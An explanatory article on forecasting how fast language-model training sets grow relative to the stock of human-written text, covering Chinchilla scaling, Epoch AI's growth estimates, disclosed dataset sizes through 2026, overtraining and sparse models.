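# Forecasting language-model training data: how fast training sets grow and how fast people write new text

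## What is being forecast, and why might training sets outgrow human writing?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by using the words so far to compute a probability for each word that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train the models mainly on text that people wrote and put on the web. Since about 2010, the largest training sets have multiplied in size from year to year, while the total amount of text people have written has grown far more slowly. A forecast of training data estimates when the training sets will be as large as the body of text developers draw from.

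The best-known forecast comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated the size of training sets and the supply of human-written text, then projected both forward. In their 2024 revision, training sets grow to match that supply at some point between 2026 and 2032. Their argument uses a few technical terms and a calculation of the resources needed for training.

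### Tokens, parameters and epochs

Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. A common short word is usually one token, and a rare word is several. In large samples of English, a token averages about 0.8 words, though the ratio varies with the text and the tokenizer. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) turned 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.7 words per token. The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) gives the size of a model's training text as 12.5 trillion tokens with its developers' own tokenizer and more than 15 trillion with any of the others they compared. Two companies could therefore train on identical text and publish figures a fifth apart. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that common tokenizers produce between 0.2 and 0.5 tokens per byte of text. That range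 is wide by engineering standards but tolerable in a forecast about quantities that differ by a factor of ten or more.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and pre-training is the long first stage that sets them. The training program goes through text, checks how much probability the model gave to each token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The loss measures the model's prediction error, so lower is better. The forecasts concern pre-training, rather than the later stages that turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions.

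An epoch is one full pass over the training set (the term is unrelated to the institute of that name). A developer who collects 10 trillion tokens and trains for four epochs has a training-set size of 10 trillion tokens, but the model sees 40 trillion. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) gives the example of someone who studies 100 bird photographs, who has 100 pieces of training data however often they go back over them. Only the training-set size can sensibly be compared with the amount that people have written. The number of tokens seen determines the cost of the run, but is a poor guide to how much the model has learned if many of the tokens are repeats. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) found that in small models, repeated text falls to half the value of fresh text after four or five epochs at ordinary ratios of text to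 model size.

### Why larger models need more text

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training a model. Kaplan and colleagues gave the usual way of counting it. To process one token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, so four more. With N parameters and D tokens seen, the total is

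C ≈ 6 × N × D

This leaves out some work that depends on the length of the passages, a small share in the models that Kaplan and colleagues studied.

A fixed compute budget therefore fixes the product of model size and training tokens, so a developer who doubles the model has to halve the tokens. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the split with the lowest loss heavily favors model size. By their estimate, text should grow only as compute to the power 0.27, so ten times the compute calls for a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times as many tokens. The large models of the next two years seem to have followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on 300 billion tokens. If the advice had held up, there would be little reason to worry about a shortage of text any time soon.

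The conclusion of Kaplan and colleagues did not hold up when Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the adjustments to the parameters shrink as training goes on. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run and read off losses partway through, which made short runs look worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length.

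The reason that text matters so much is visible in the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss and E is the part no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added because the model is finite, and the third is the loss added because it was trained on a finite amount of text. Making the model larger shrinks only the second term. Past some point, the third term is larger than the second, and adding parameters does little to reduce the loss.

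Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split of compute between model size and text in three ways. They took the lowest loss reached at each level of compute, varied model size at nine fixed budgets, and fitted the formula above. The three methods implied that text should grow as compute to the power 0.50, 0.51 or 0.54. A hundredfold increase in compute would therefore call for ten to twelve times as much text, compared with three and a half times under the earlier exponent. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher, a model four times its size. Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6% of the questions on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

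Their results come to about 20 tokens per parameter, and a model with this split is compute-optimal. Putting D = 20 × N into the compute formula gives

D ≈ √(20 × C / 6)

so that the text grows with the square root of compute. Take a model with 1 trillion parameters. It needs about 20 trillion tokens, which is 16 trillion words, or 160 million books of 100,000 words each. Training it takes 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. (Hoffmann and colleagues' own projection for this size is 21.2 trillion tokens and 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP.) For a model ten times larger they project 216 trillion tokens and about a hundred times the compute.

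This square root links the demand for text to the growth of computing. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The square root of five is about 2.2, close to the 2.4-fold yearly growth in training sets that Villalobos and colleagues measured, although another Epoch AI page gives 3.7-fold for the growth in training sets.

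Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested the 20-to-1 rule in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*. They found that the parameter counts in the original study were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, reran the fits under each reading, and still got a ratio of about 20. This supports the analysis of those 400 models but is weaker evidence about newer data and designs. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) points out that model size and training text grow at the same rate only if the exponents α and β are equal, and in some recent experiments equal growth does not hold. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports a best ratio that declines as models get larger. In *Skaling* (2026), a formula of the type Hoffmann and colleagues used, extrapolated from a newer set of runs to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while direct estimates from the same runs give 20 to 40.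 If the ratio falls as compute grows, the need for text grows more slowly than the square root of compute, and a forecast that assumes square-root growth will predict too early a date for training sets to outgrow human writing.

Developers have so far tended to use more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal, which is called overtraining. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget, and that most developers also have to pay to run the model afterwards. They overtrain on purpose because a smaller model costs less each time someone uses it. Villalobos and colleagues put Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 15 trillion tokens for 8 billion parameters, at close to a hundred times the compute-optimal ratio.

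The rule also describes dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of the network for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) trained on 33 trillion tokens, has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates only 49 billion for any one token. That makes about 21 tokens per total parameter, or about 670 per active parameter. By the formula, with active parameters, the run took about 10²⁵ FLOP. A forecaster who knew only that figure and the 20-to-1 rule would have predicted fewer than 6 trillion tokens. The 33 trillion may include repeats, but the forecast would still have been far too low.

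### A multiplying demand and a slow-growing stock

The forecast compares the size of training sets with the stock of text, which is all the text of a given kind that exists at a given date. Annual production is the new text that people write in a year. The stock grows by less than this amount because some old text disappears, as when the owners of web pages stop paying for them or redesign a site. If a stock of 100 units gains 12 in a year and loses 7, annual production is 12% of the stock, but the stock grows by only 5%.

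Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the text indexed by search engines has a net growth rate of between 0 and 10% a year. At 5% a year, that stock would become 1.6 times as large in ten years, while a training set that multiplies by 2.4 each year would become more than 6,000 times as large. No plausible correction to the 5% would close that gap, so training sets must eventually become as large as the stock if both trends continue. Much of the dispute is about whether they will continue.

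Once training sets reach the size of the stock of human-written text, developers can no longer make the next one larger by collecting more of what already exists. The growth of training sets then has to fall from 140% a year to the few per cent by which the stock grows, unless developers find text, or a substitute for it, somewhere else. Calling this "running out" is slightly misleading, because training doesn't use text up, and the same pages remain available for the next model and to every competitor.

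People who talk about a shortage of text for AI may be asking when a single training run will use all the good public text. Villalobos and colleagues try to answer this question by comparing the largest training sets with the effective stock of text, which excludes low-quality text and counts useful repetition of the rest.

The yearly growth of training sets overtakes the yearly supply of new text years before training sets become as large as the whole stock of text. Suppose the largest training set holds 10 trillion tokens and multiplies by 2.4 a year, while an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens grows by 5% a year. These round numbers are close to those Villalobos and colleagues used for 2024. In the first year, the training set gains 14 trillion tokens and the stock gains 15 trillion. In the second year, the training set gains 34 trillion and the stock gains 16 trillion. The developer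 can still draw on a large backlog of older text, so the training set does not match the stock until a little over four years from the start.

Progress need not slow when the stock is fully used. In a summary of the revised *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) note that developers could keep enlarging their models on a fixed body of text, which would shrink the second term of the loss formula while the third stayed the same. They estimate that the gains could equal those from up to two further orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling before they level off. Synthetic data (text that models write), other kinds of data and more efficient training could add to that. Progress could also slow sooner, for reasons unrelated to text.

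Public statements often treat these questions as one. TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'* reports that Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, claimed in a livestream that developers had "exhausted basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge" in the previous year. Andrew Duncan of the Alan Turing Institute connected this claim with an academic paper that forecast that public data might run out by 2026. But such a forecast is about how much public text developers can collect. It does not imply that any model has already trained on all human knowledge, most of which is not published on the open web.

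### What makes text good enough to count

The first of these questions depends on what "good" means. Most people would expect a model to learn more from books or Wikipedia than from YouTube comments. Villalobos and colleagues share this intuition but acknowledge that there is no standard measure of data quality. They use a working definition, which they call vague, that one dataset is of higher quality than another if training on it gives a better model at a similar size.

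This definition is testable, but it means that nobody can judge a text's quality just by reading it, and some test results have been surprising. Villalobos and colleagues cite work in which carefully filtered web pages beat collections that people had selected by hand, and other work in which a mixed collection gave better results when the share of web text rose to between 40 and 70%. Quality in this sense is more a property of a collection and its filtering than of a single page. It can also depend on what the developer wants the model to do, since a set that is excellent for programming may be poor for conversation. Estimates of the usable stock can therefore change a good deal even if nobody writes anything new. The finding about filtered web pages alone led Villalobos and colleagues to raise their figure for high-quality text fivefold between 2022 and 2024.

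## How fast have training sets grown?

The best-known growth rates for language-model training sets come from a single Epoch AI database. It covers more than 3,700 machine-learning models going back to the 1950s, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. For each model, Epoch's staff record the publication date and, where they can find or estimate it, the number of distinct datapoints in the training set. To measure the trend, they plot training-set size against publication date and fit a line.

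### Fitting the line

If a quantity multiplies by the same number every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year and makes a straight line on a chart. The fit therefore has the form

log₁₀ D = a + b × t

where D is the training-set size, t is the publication date in years, and b is the slope in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. The demand growth factor, G, is 10 to the power b. A slope of 0.38 gives a G of about 2.4.

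Villalobos and colleagues made that estimate by fitting the line to about 80 large language models published between 2010 and 2024, selected from a set of over 300 models. To get a margin of error, they used a bootstrap, which means repeatedly drawing a new random sample of models from the original sample, with repeats allowed, and refitting the line each time. The middle 95% of slopes ran from 0.27 to 0.48, or growth of 1.9-fold to 3.0-fold a year.

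A bootstrap shows how much the slope depends on a few particular models, but not whether the sample contains the right kind of models or whether the text counts in the database are correct.

### Why the published rates disagree

Epoch AI's first analysis, in 2022, found that training sets for language systems grew about 1.7-fold a year (a slope of 0.22, with an interval of 0.18 to 0.28). A later Epoch AI data page gives 3.7-fold a year (a slope of 0.57), without a margin of error or a fitting period. Both rates fall outside the interval of Villalobos and colleagues. In five years, a training set would grow 13-fold at the lowest rate, 80-fold at the rate from Villalobos and colleagues, and nearly 700-fold at the highest.

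Most of the gap between the first two rates probably comes from the different years they cover. The 2022 fit covered 79 systems going back to 1990 and ended just as developers were revising their views on how much text a model needs. GPT-3's training set held about 370 billion words in 2020. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, after the Chinchilla results, and the 2022 fit misses nearly all of that rise.

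The choice of models probably explains more of the gap between 2.4 and 3.7 than the period does, because both samples begin in 2010 and the later one adds little more than a year. The 199 rows in the table Epoch AI publishes with its 3.7-fold rate include translation systems, question-answering systems and models that match images with captions. Villalobos and colleagues kept only large language models. About 20 of the rows, all from 2015 to 2020, are experiments on one of two small standard collections, of roughly 0.9 million and 2 million words. Researchers used these collections to compare model designs, so they had no reason to make them bigger. Such experiments disappear from the table after 2020, which by itself makes the average size jump.

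Yearly medians from the same table show how large this effect can be. The median training set grew 7.5-fold a year, from 2 million datapoints in 2017 to about 20 trillion in the first eight months of 2025. Over the same years the largest set only doubled each year, from 130 billion to 36 trillion (leaving out one doubtful entry, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b). Even if the comparison starts in 2021, when the small collections were no longer in the table, the median grew 3.3-fold a year and the largest set 2.1-fold. A line fitted to every row therefore reflects both the growth of the largest sets and the narrowing gap between them and the typical notable model's set, but only the growth of the largest sets helps predict when a single training run will need all the good text.

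Some of the early rows also understate dataset size because they count training examples instead of words. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* tells contributors to count words for a language model but training examples for a text classifier. The table lists 6,200 datapoints for AdaRNN, a 2014 system, and each is probably a whole message.

The rules for inclusion have changed too. Under the guide in early 2024, a model qualified as notable if it set a record on a recognized benchmark, had over 1,000 citations, mattered historically or had significant use. Our World in Data now lists a further criterion, a training cost above one million dollars. Hardly any language model of the early 2010s could have met it, so it mostly adds expensive recent models with large training sets. If Epoch AI applied this criterion to the sample behind the 3.7-fold rate, it would have raised that rate.

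A simpler check is to track the largest training set to date instead of the average. Its size grew 97-fold from GPT-3 in May 2020 to Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025, or about 2.5-fold a year. This is close to the estimate of Villalobos and colleagues and is the best support for using their rate over those five years.

The growth rate depends heavily on the starting point. Google's translation system GNMT already had 390 billion datapoints in September 2016, slightly more than GPT-3 had four years later. From GNMT to Qwen3, growth was only 1.7-fold a year, the same as the 2022 rate. Part of the rise after 2020 was also a one-time correction, when developers followed Chinchilla in using about five times as much text for the same compute. Without that factor of five, growth from GPT-3 to Qwen3 would have been about 1.8-fold a year. This is a rough calculation, since developers later overtrained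 their models well past Chinchilla's ratio, and they can go further as long as they are willing to pay for it.

### Words, tokens and repeated text

Epoch AI's guide specifies that dataset sizes be recorded in words rather than tokens, but the entries don't follow this consistently. DBRX, a model from Databricks, is listed at 9 trillion datapoints, which looks like its reported 12 trillion tokens converted at 0.75 words each. Llama 3 is listed at 15 trillion, which is its number of tokens. Our World in Data republishes the series and gives the unit as words in one place and tokens in another. In June 2024, Epoch AI also revised its guidance on estimating dataset sizes, according to its *Changelog*, so the 2.4-fold and 3.7-fold rates may be based on slightly different rules.

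Mixing words and tokens has only a small effect on the estimated growth rate. If every early entry were in words and every late one in tokens, total growth would be overstated by about a third. Over five years, that would make a true annual growth rate of 2.3-fold look like 2.4-fold.

Repetition can distort the slope more. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a small Tamil model, distinguishes with unusual care between the text available after cleaning, the 39.4 billion distinct tokens in the training set, and the 50 billion tokens used to train the model, including repeats. Counting all 50 billion as distinct would overstate the set by 27%. The developers also had 8.8 billion tokens of translated Tamil but capped it at about 1.5 billion, because translated data had made an earlier model worse. Even the distinct tokens are not all human writing, since people wrote only roughly 0.02 billion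 of the about 1.35 billion training tokens of Tamil in Latin letters.

Larger developers often publish a single figure, and it can be hard to tell whether it is the size of the dataset or the number of tokens used in training, which counts repeated text each time. If recent entries counted each text twice on average and entries from five years earlier counted it once, the slope would rise by 0.06, and true growth of 2.1-fold a year would look like 2.4-fold. A single figure can also understate the size of a dataset. GPT-3 was trained on only 300 billion tokens because OpenAI didn't use everything it had collected, so a forecaster who took that number as the size of the dataset would start the trend line too low.

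Training in stages makes the counts even less certain. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, reports 27 trillion tokens for the main corpus and 28.5 trillion for all stages of the base model. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a first stage that the developers planned at about 8 trillion tokens but ended at 6.4 trillion, so the planned figure overstates the data used. Token counts can also understate the amount of text, as with *Motif 3*, whose tokenizer can merge several words into one token.

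The most doubtful entry in Epoch AI's table is gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. It is listed with 150 trillion datapoints, four times as many as any other model in the table. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, released the same day, is listed with 23 trillion. OpenAI had no obvious reason to collect such different amounts of text for the two models, so it seems more likely that someone at Epoch AI calculated the datapoints from compute. Under the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is compute, N is parameters and D is datapoints, the table's figures imply 5.4 billion parameters for the larger model and 4.0 billion for the smaller. Those are close to the number of parameters each model activates per token.

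If the entry was produced that way, the 150 trillion is at best a count of tokens seen in training, including an unknown amount of repetition. A single entry like this can change the trend considerably, since growth is 3.2-fold a year from GPT-3 to gpt-oss-120b but 2.5-fold from GPT-3 to Qwen3.

### Disclosed sizes up to 2026

Developers of open models (those whose parameters anyone can download) are now the main source of token counts. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reported training on 15.5 trillion tokens in *Kimi K2* (2025), and Xiaomi reports 27 trillion for MiMo-V2.5-Pro. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives figures for two smaller projects. The nonprofit Ai2 used 5.93 trillion tokens for the first stage of Olmo 3 and 150 billion afterwards, and the developers of SmolLM3 used 8 trillion and then 3.2 trillion.

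The table gives sizes in trillions of tokens, except for GPT-3, where the unit is words. Some figures are probably tokens seen rather than distinct tokens.

| Model | Developer | Date | Size (trillions) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 0.37 | Epoch AI |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 1.4 | Epoch AI |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta | July 2023 | 2 | Epoch AI |
| Llama 3 | Meta | April 2024 | 15 | Epoch AI |
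| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | September 2024 | 18 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 15 | Epoch AI |
| Llama 4 | Meta | April 2025 | 30 or more, not all text | Epoch AI |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 15.5 | *Kimi K2* |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu AI | August 2025 | 23 | Epoch AI |
| Olmo 3 | Ai2 | 2025 | 6.1 | *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* |
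| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | February 2026 | 28.5 | *GLM-5* |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Xiaomi | 2026 | 27 | Xiaomi |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 | DeepSeek |
| Motif 3 | Motif | August 2026 | 12.5 | *Motif 3* |
| A.X K2 | A.X K2 team | August 2026 | 8.2 | *A.X K2 Technical Report* |

Between Llama 3 in April 2024 and Qwen3 in April 2025, the largest disclosed text set grew by a factor of 2.4, the same rate that Villalobos and colleagues had fitted to earlier years. No later model in the table has a larger disclosed set. Had the trend continued from Qwen3, the largest set would contain about 125 trillion tokens by October 2026. The largest 2026 figure is about a quarter of that.

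Individual developers have kept adding text, but more slowly than the old trend. DeepSeek went from 15 trillion tokens to 33 trillion in about a year and a half, or 1.7-fold a year. Zhipu AI's total rose by 24% in the six months between GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, or about 1.5-fold a year if both figures cover all stages. For code, *GLM-5* reports the growth in distinct text, which was 28% after the removal of near-duplicates. The added code came from fresh copies of code-hosting sites and more web pages that contain code. The largest sets of 2026 are fairly close in size, between 27 and 33 trillion tokens. The smaller ones reflect their developers' budgets more than any limit on text.

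Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 may have been trained on more text than Qwen3. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Kimi K2, and with the same number of tokens per parameter it would have needed about 43 trillion tokens, more than Qwen3. But Moonshot claims that a new design and better training and data recipes made training about 2.5 times as efficient as before, which could have reduced the need for text. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* noted that the company had not disclosed the training datasets at launch. Moonshot published a detailed technical report on July 27, according to Lv (2026) in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The table omits Kimi K3 because an estimate based on model size alone is too weak to include.

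Growth in disclosed training sets therefore seems to have slowed since early 2025, and it may have stopped for the largest ones. The reason isn't clear from the counts alone. Developers may have run short of text they considered good enough, or they may have found that extra compute was more useful in later stages of training.

### The companies that publish nothing

The slowdown appears in data from companies that publish their token counts, and the companies with the largest known training runs mostly don't. Epoch AI's table has no Claude or Gemini models. Google's last entry is PaLM 2, from May 2023, and the only OpenAI models after GPT-4 are the two versions of gpt-oss. Companies that release a model's parameters don't always publish its token count either. Mistral AI released the parameters of Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, but NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*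 lists every property of the training data as undisclosed, and the European Open Source AI Index found no information about the text used in pre-training.

The models missing from the training-set table are not a random sample. They include xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run for which Epoch AI gives an estimate, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Qwen3, which has the largest text training set in the table apart from gpt-oss-120b, took about a hundredth of that compute. Since 2024, the disclosed trend has therefore mainly followed developers who use fairly little compute to train models on a great deal of text. Their decisions about overtraining affect the slope as much as growth in compute does. The largest disclosed set is only a lower limit on the largest set in use, so training sets at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could keep growing even if the disclosed ones did not.

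Forecasters can try to fill the gap with estimates based on compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run with Grok 4's compute would use about 41 trillion tokens if all the compute went into pre-training. Villalobos and colleagues consider fivefold overtraining a reasonable choice for developers, which would raise the estimate by a factor of the square root of five, to about 91 trillion. The lower estimate is close to the old trend, which, extended from Llama 3, reaches 45 trillion tokens in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4.

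This is weak evidence that the trend continued in training sets whose sizes were not reported, because the calculation assumes the link between compute and training-set size that counting the text would test. Villalobos and colleagues left GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra out of their regression because neither developer had reported a size. They used the 20-to-1 rule only as a check, and got about 13 trillion tokens for models of that class. Epoch AI's later table lists 4.9 trillion datapoints for GPT-4. Converting words to tokens would close only a small part of that gap, leaving a factor of two, which is about ten months of growth at 2.4-fold a year.

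## How are training-set sizes projected forward?

Disclosed training sets have hardly grown since early 2025, and the largest developers don't publish the sizes of theirs, so any forecast depends heavily on the method of extrapolation. Villalobos and colleagues make two projections, one from past growth in training text and one from expected growth in compute, and then combine them.

### Extending the past rate

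The simplest projection assumes that training sets keep multiplying by the same factor each year:

D(y) = D(y₀) × G^(y − y₀)

Here D(y₀) is the size of the largest training sets in a starting year y₀, and G is the demand growth factor. Villalobos and colleagues start from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and set G to 2.4, which gives 58 trillion tokens in 2026 and about 1,900 trillion in 2030.

The projection treats both the starting size and the yearly growth factor, G, as uncertain. A starting size that is wrong by a factor of two shifts the projection by only about nine and a half months, but an error in G compounds every year. Across the 95% interval for G, from 1.9 to 3.0, the largest training set of 2030 could hold from about 400 trillion to over 7,000 trillion tokens.

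The formula also leaves out the growth in compute that made larger training sets worthwhile. Chip production, electricity and money all limit compute, so Villalobos and colleagues expect the trend to slow eventually even if text were unlimited.

### Working back from compute

The other method starts with C(y), the compute that the largest training run will use in year y, and applies the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter:

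D(y) = √(20 × C(y) / 6)

A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need roughly 400 trillion tokens for a model with 20 trillion parameters, because 20 × C / 6 is about 1.7 × 10²⁹ and its square root is about 4 × 10¹⁴. Villalobos and colleagues expect demand to match the effective stock at about this size of run.

Compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which gives a G of √5, or about 2.2. Epoch AI's 90% interval for that trend, four- to sixfold, gives a G of 2.0 to 2.4.

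Villalobos and colleagues took C(y) from an earlier projection of compute, which extrapolates the growth rates seen between 2010 and 2022 and includes scenarios where spending on compute rises to 1% of gross world product. The resulting curve stays close to the historical trend until about 2030 and then flattens.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a newer report commissioned by Google DeepMind, projects that the largest runs will reach about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a run needs about 580 trillion tokens, less than a third of what the past rate gives. The report puts this growth at four- to fivefold a year, but it starts from leading models at roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. To reach the same level from Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, compute would have to grow only about threefold a year, for a G of 1.7.

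The exact ratio matters less for growth than whether it is stable. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), one of the more recent tests, found a best ratio of 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two large collections of web text, with no clear trend as compute increased. A ratio of 11 would reduce the text needed for any given run by about a quarter but leave G unchanged.

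### Mixing the two projections

The final projection of Villalobos and colleagues gives the two methods equal weight:

F(y) = ½ × F_H(y) + ½ × F_C(y)

Each F is a cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that the largest training set in year y is below a given size. F_H comes from the historical rate and F_C from compute. The mixture weights the two methods equally, so if the historical method gives a 20% chance that the largest training set is below 300 trillion tokens and the compute method gives 40%, the mixture gives 30%. This keeps the extreme outcomes that averaging the two sizes would hide.

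Villalobos and colleagues combine the two methods because the historical one is simpler but seems to conflict with reasonable assumptions about compute. They weight the methods equally, based on a judgment about their own uncertainty. The close match between the two projections up to 2030 is weaker evidence than it seems, because growth in compute drove much of the past growth in text. If the relationship between compute and text has changed, both projections will be wrong in the same direction.

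Three things can change that relationship or the growth of compute itself. Let c be the yearly growth factor of the compute in the largest run, p the yearly change in the share of that compute spent on pre-training, and r the yearly change in tokens per parameter. Then

G = √(c × p × r)

If c is 5 and the other two are 1, G is 2.2. A one-time change in the ratio moves the whole projection up or down, but G changes only if the ratio keeps changing from year to year.

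### What overtraining costs

A developer who overtrains by a factor of k uses k times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter. With the same compute, the model must be √k times smaller and the training set √k times larger. Fivefold overtraining therefore takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much text. If compute grows fivefold a year, switching to fivefold overtraining increases demand for text as much as one extra year of compute growth.

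Overtraining also raises the loss somewhat. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that a compute-optimal model's reducible loss, the part above the floor E, is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.15. The table uses this figure to estimate the rough effect of overtraining, assuming for simplicity that the two exponents in the loss formula are equal. All values are multiples of those for a compute-optimal run.

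| Overtraining | Text at equal compute | Model size at equal compute | Training compute at equal loss | Model size at equal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 2.2 | 0.45 | 1.2 | 0.49 |
| 10× | 3.2 | 0.32 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
| 100× | 10 | 0.10 | 4.4 | 0.21 |

Fivefold overtraining takes about 20% more training compute and produces an equally good model of half the size, which takes half as much compute to run. Running a model takes a third as many operations per token as training it, so the smaller model saves compute overall once it has processed about 1.25 times as many tokens in use as the compute-optimal model would have needed for training. Going from fivefold to hundredfold overtraining saves compute only once this ratio exceeds 30.

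Villalobos and colleagues turn this tradeoff into a model of profit. A developer chooses the model size N, the amount of text D and the price P per token to maximize

I × (P − 2N) − 6 × N × D

where I is the number of tokens that customers buy. A fixed compute budget has to cover both training and running. Demand is proportional to L^(−r) × P^(−h), where L is the reducible loss. In this expression, r measures how strongly customers respond to quality (it is unrelated to the r in the formula for G), and h measures how strongly they respond to price.

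The best policy depends on these two numbers. With r at 7 and h at 1.1, the best policy is to train close to the Chinchilla ratio. Raising h to 2 gives about fivefold overtraining, because the developer can then sell many more tokens from a small, cheap model. With r at 10 and h at 2.4, overtraining increases with compute and reaches about a hundredfold at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Villalobos and colleagues tried these values without measuring real demand, and they left out the cost of collecting text. Their results show that hundredfold overtraining could be profitable, but are weak evidence that it will happen.

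The largest models are usually less overtrained, because the extra training compute costs the most for them. Epoch AI lists 214 tokens per parameter for Meta's Llama 3 70B, about eleven times the Chinchilla ratio, and 39 for Llama 3.1 405B, about twice the ratio. The 8-billion-parameter version was trained at close to a hundred times the ratio, but it used about the same 15 trillion tokens as the other two, so Meta did not have to collect more text for it.

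Developers may have another reason to overtrain when a system tries each question many times, because a model half the size can make twice as many attempts with the same compute. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) added the number of attempts to the loss formula and fitted it to 106 small models. When they counted the compute used for the attempts, the best ratio was far above 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained heavily overtrained models, which did better than compute-optimal ones when both used the same amount of compute to run.

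These models had at most 901 million parameters, and the forecasts extend to 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 10,000 times the compute of any model in the fit. Roberts and colleagues also count a question as solved if any attempt is correct. A correct attempt helps a user only when something can identify it, as a test suite can for code.

Tokens per parameter have kept rising in open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that the ratio has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, counting only active parameters, and that recent models are at about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. If the ratio kept rising this fast and compute grew fivefold a year, G would be 3.9. But further overtraining takes steadily more compute, and part of the rise comes from a change in model design.

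### Sparse models need more text for the same compute

For mixture-of-experts models, also called sparse models, it's unclear whether the total or the active parameters should determine the amount of training text. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 22 tokens per total parameter but 400 per active parameter, according to Epoch AI, and Kimi K2 was trained on 16 and 484, respectively. For a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 20 tokens per active parameter would mean 400 trillion tokens, and 400 per active parameter would mean about 1,800 trillion.

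Recent experiments suggest that sparser models, which use a smaller share of their parameters for each token, need more text. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found that as this share falls, the best total number of parameters rises and the best number of active parameters falls, at every compute budget. With fewer active parameters, the same amount of compute can process more training tokens.

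Developers also have a strong reason to make models sparser. In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), loss kept falling as the share of active experts was reduced to 0.8%, the lowest share tested, with compute per token held constant. The runs were small, at most 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) finds a much higher theoretical optimum, with 40% of parameters active in a 30-billion-parameter model and 22% in a 671-billion-parameter model, but it recommends lower shares when efficiency is also considered. DeepSeek-V3 activates 5.5% of its 671 billion parameters.

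Adding parameters without adding text also seems to hurt reasoning. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that recall of facts improves with more parameters, while reasoning is best near 20 tokens per parameter and gets worse when the ratio is too low. A developer who wants a sparse model to reason well therefore can't keep adding experts without also adding training text.

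Switching to sparse models affects the growth of training sets less than it affects the amount of text used in any single run. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical analysis, concludes that text and active parameters should still grow together, and that adding experts mostly changes the constants in the scaling law rather than the exponents. If that is right, the switch raises demand for text once, and G stays higher only while models keep getting sparser.

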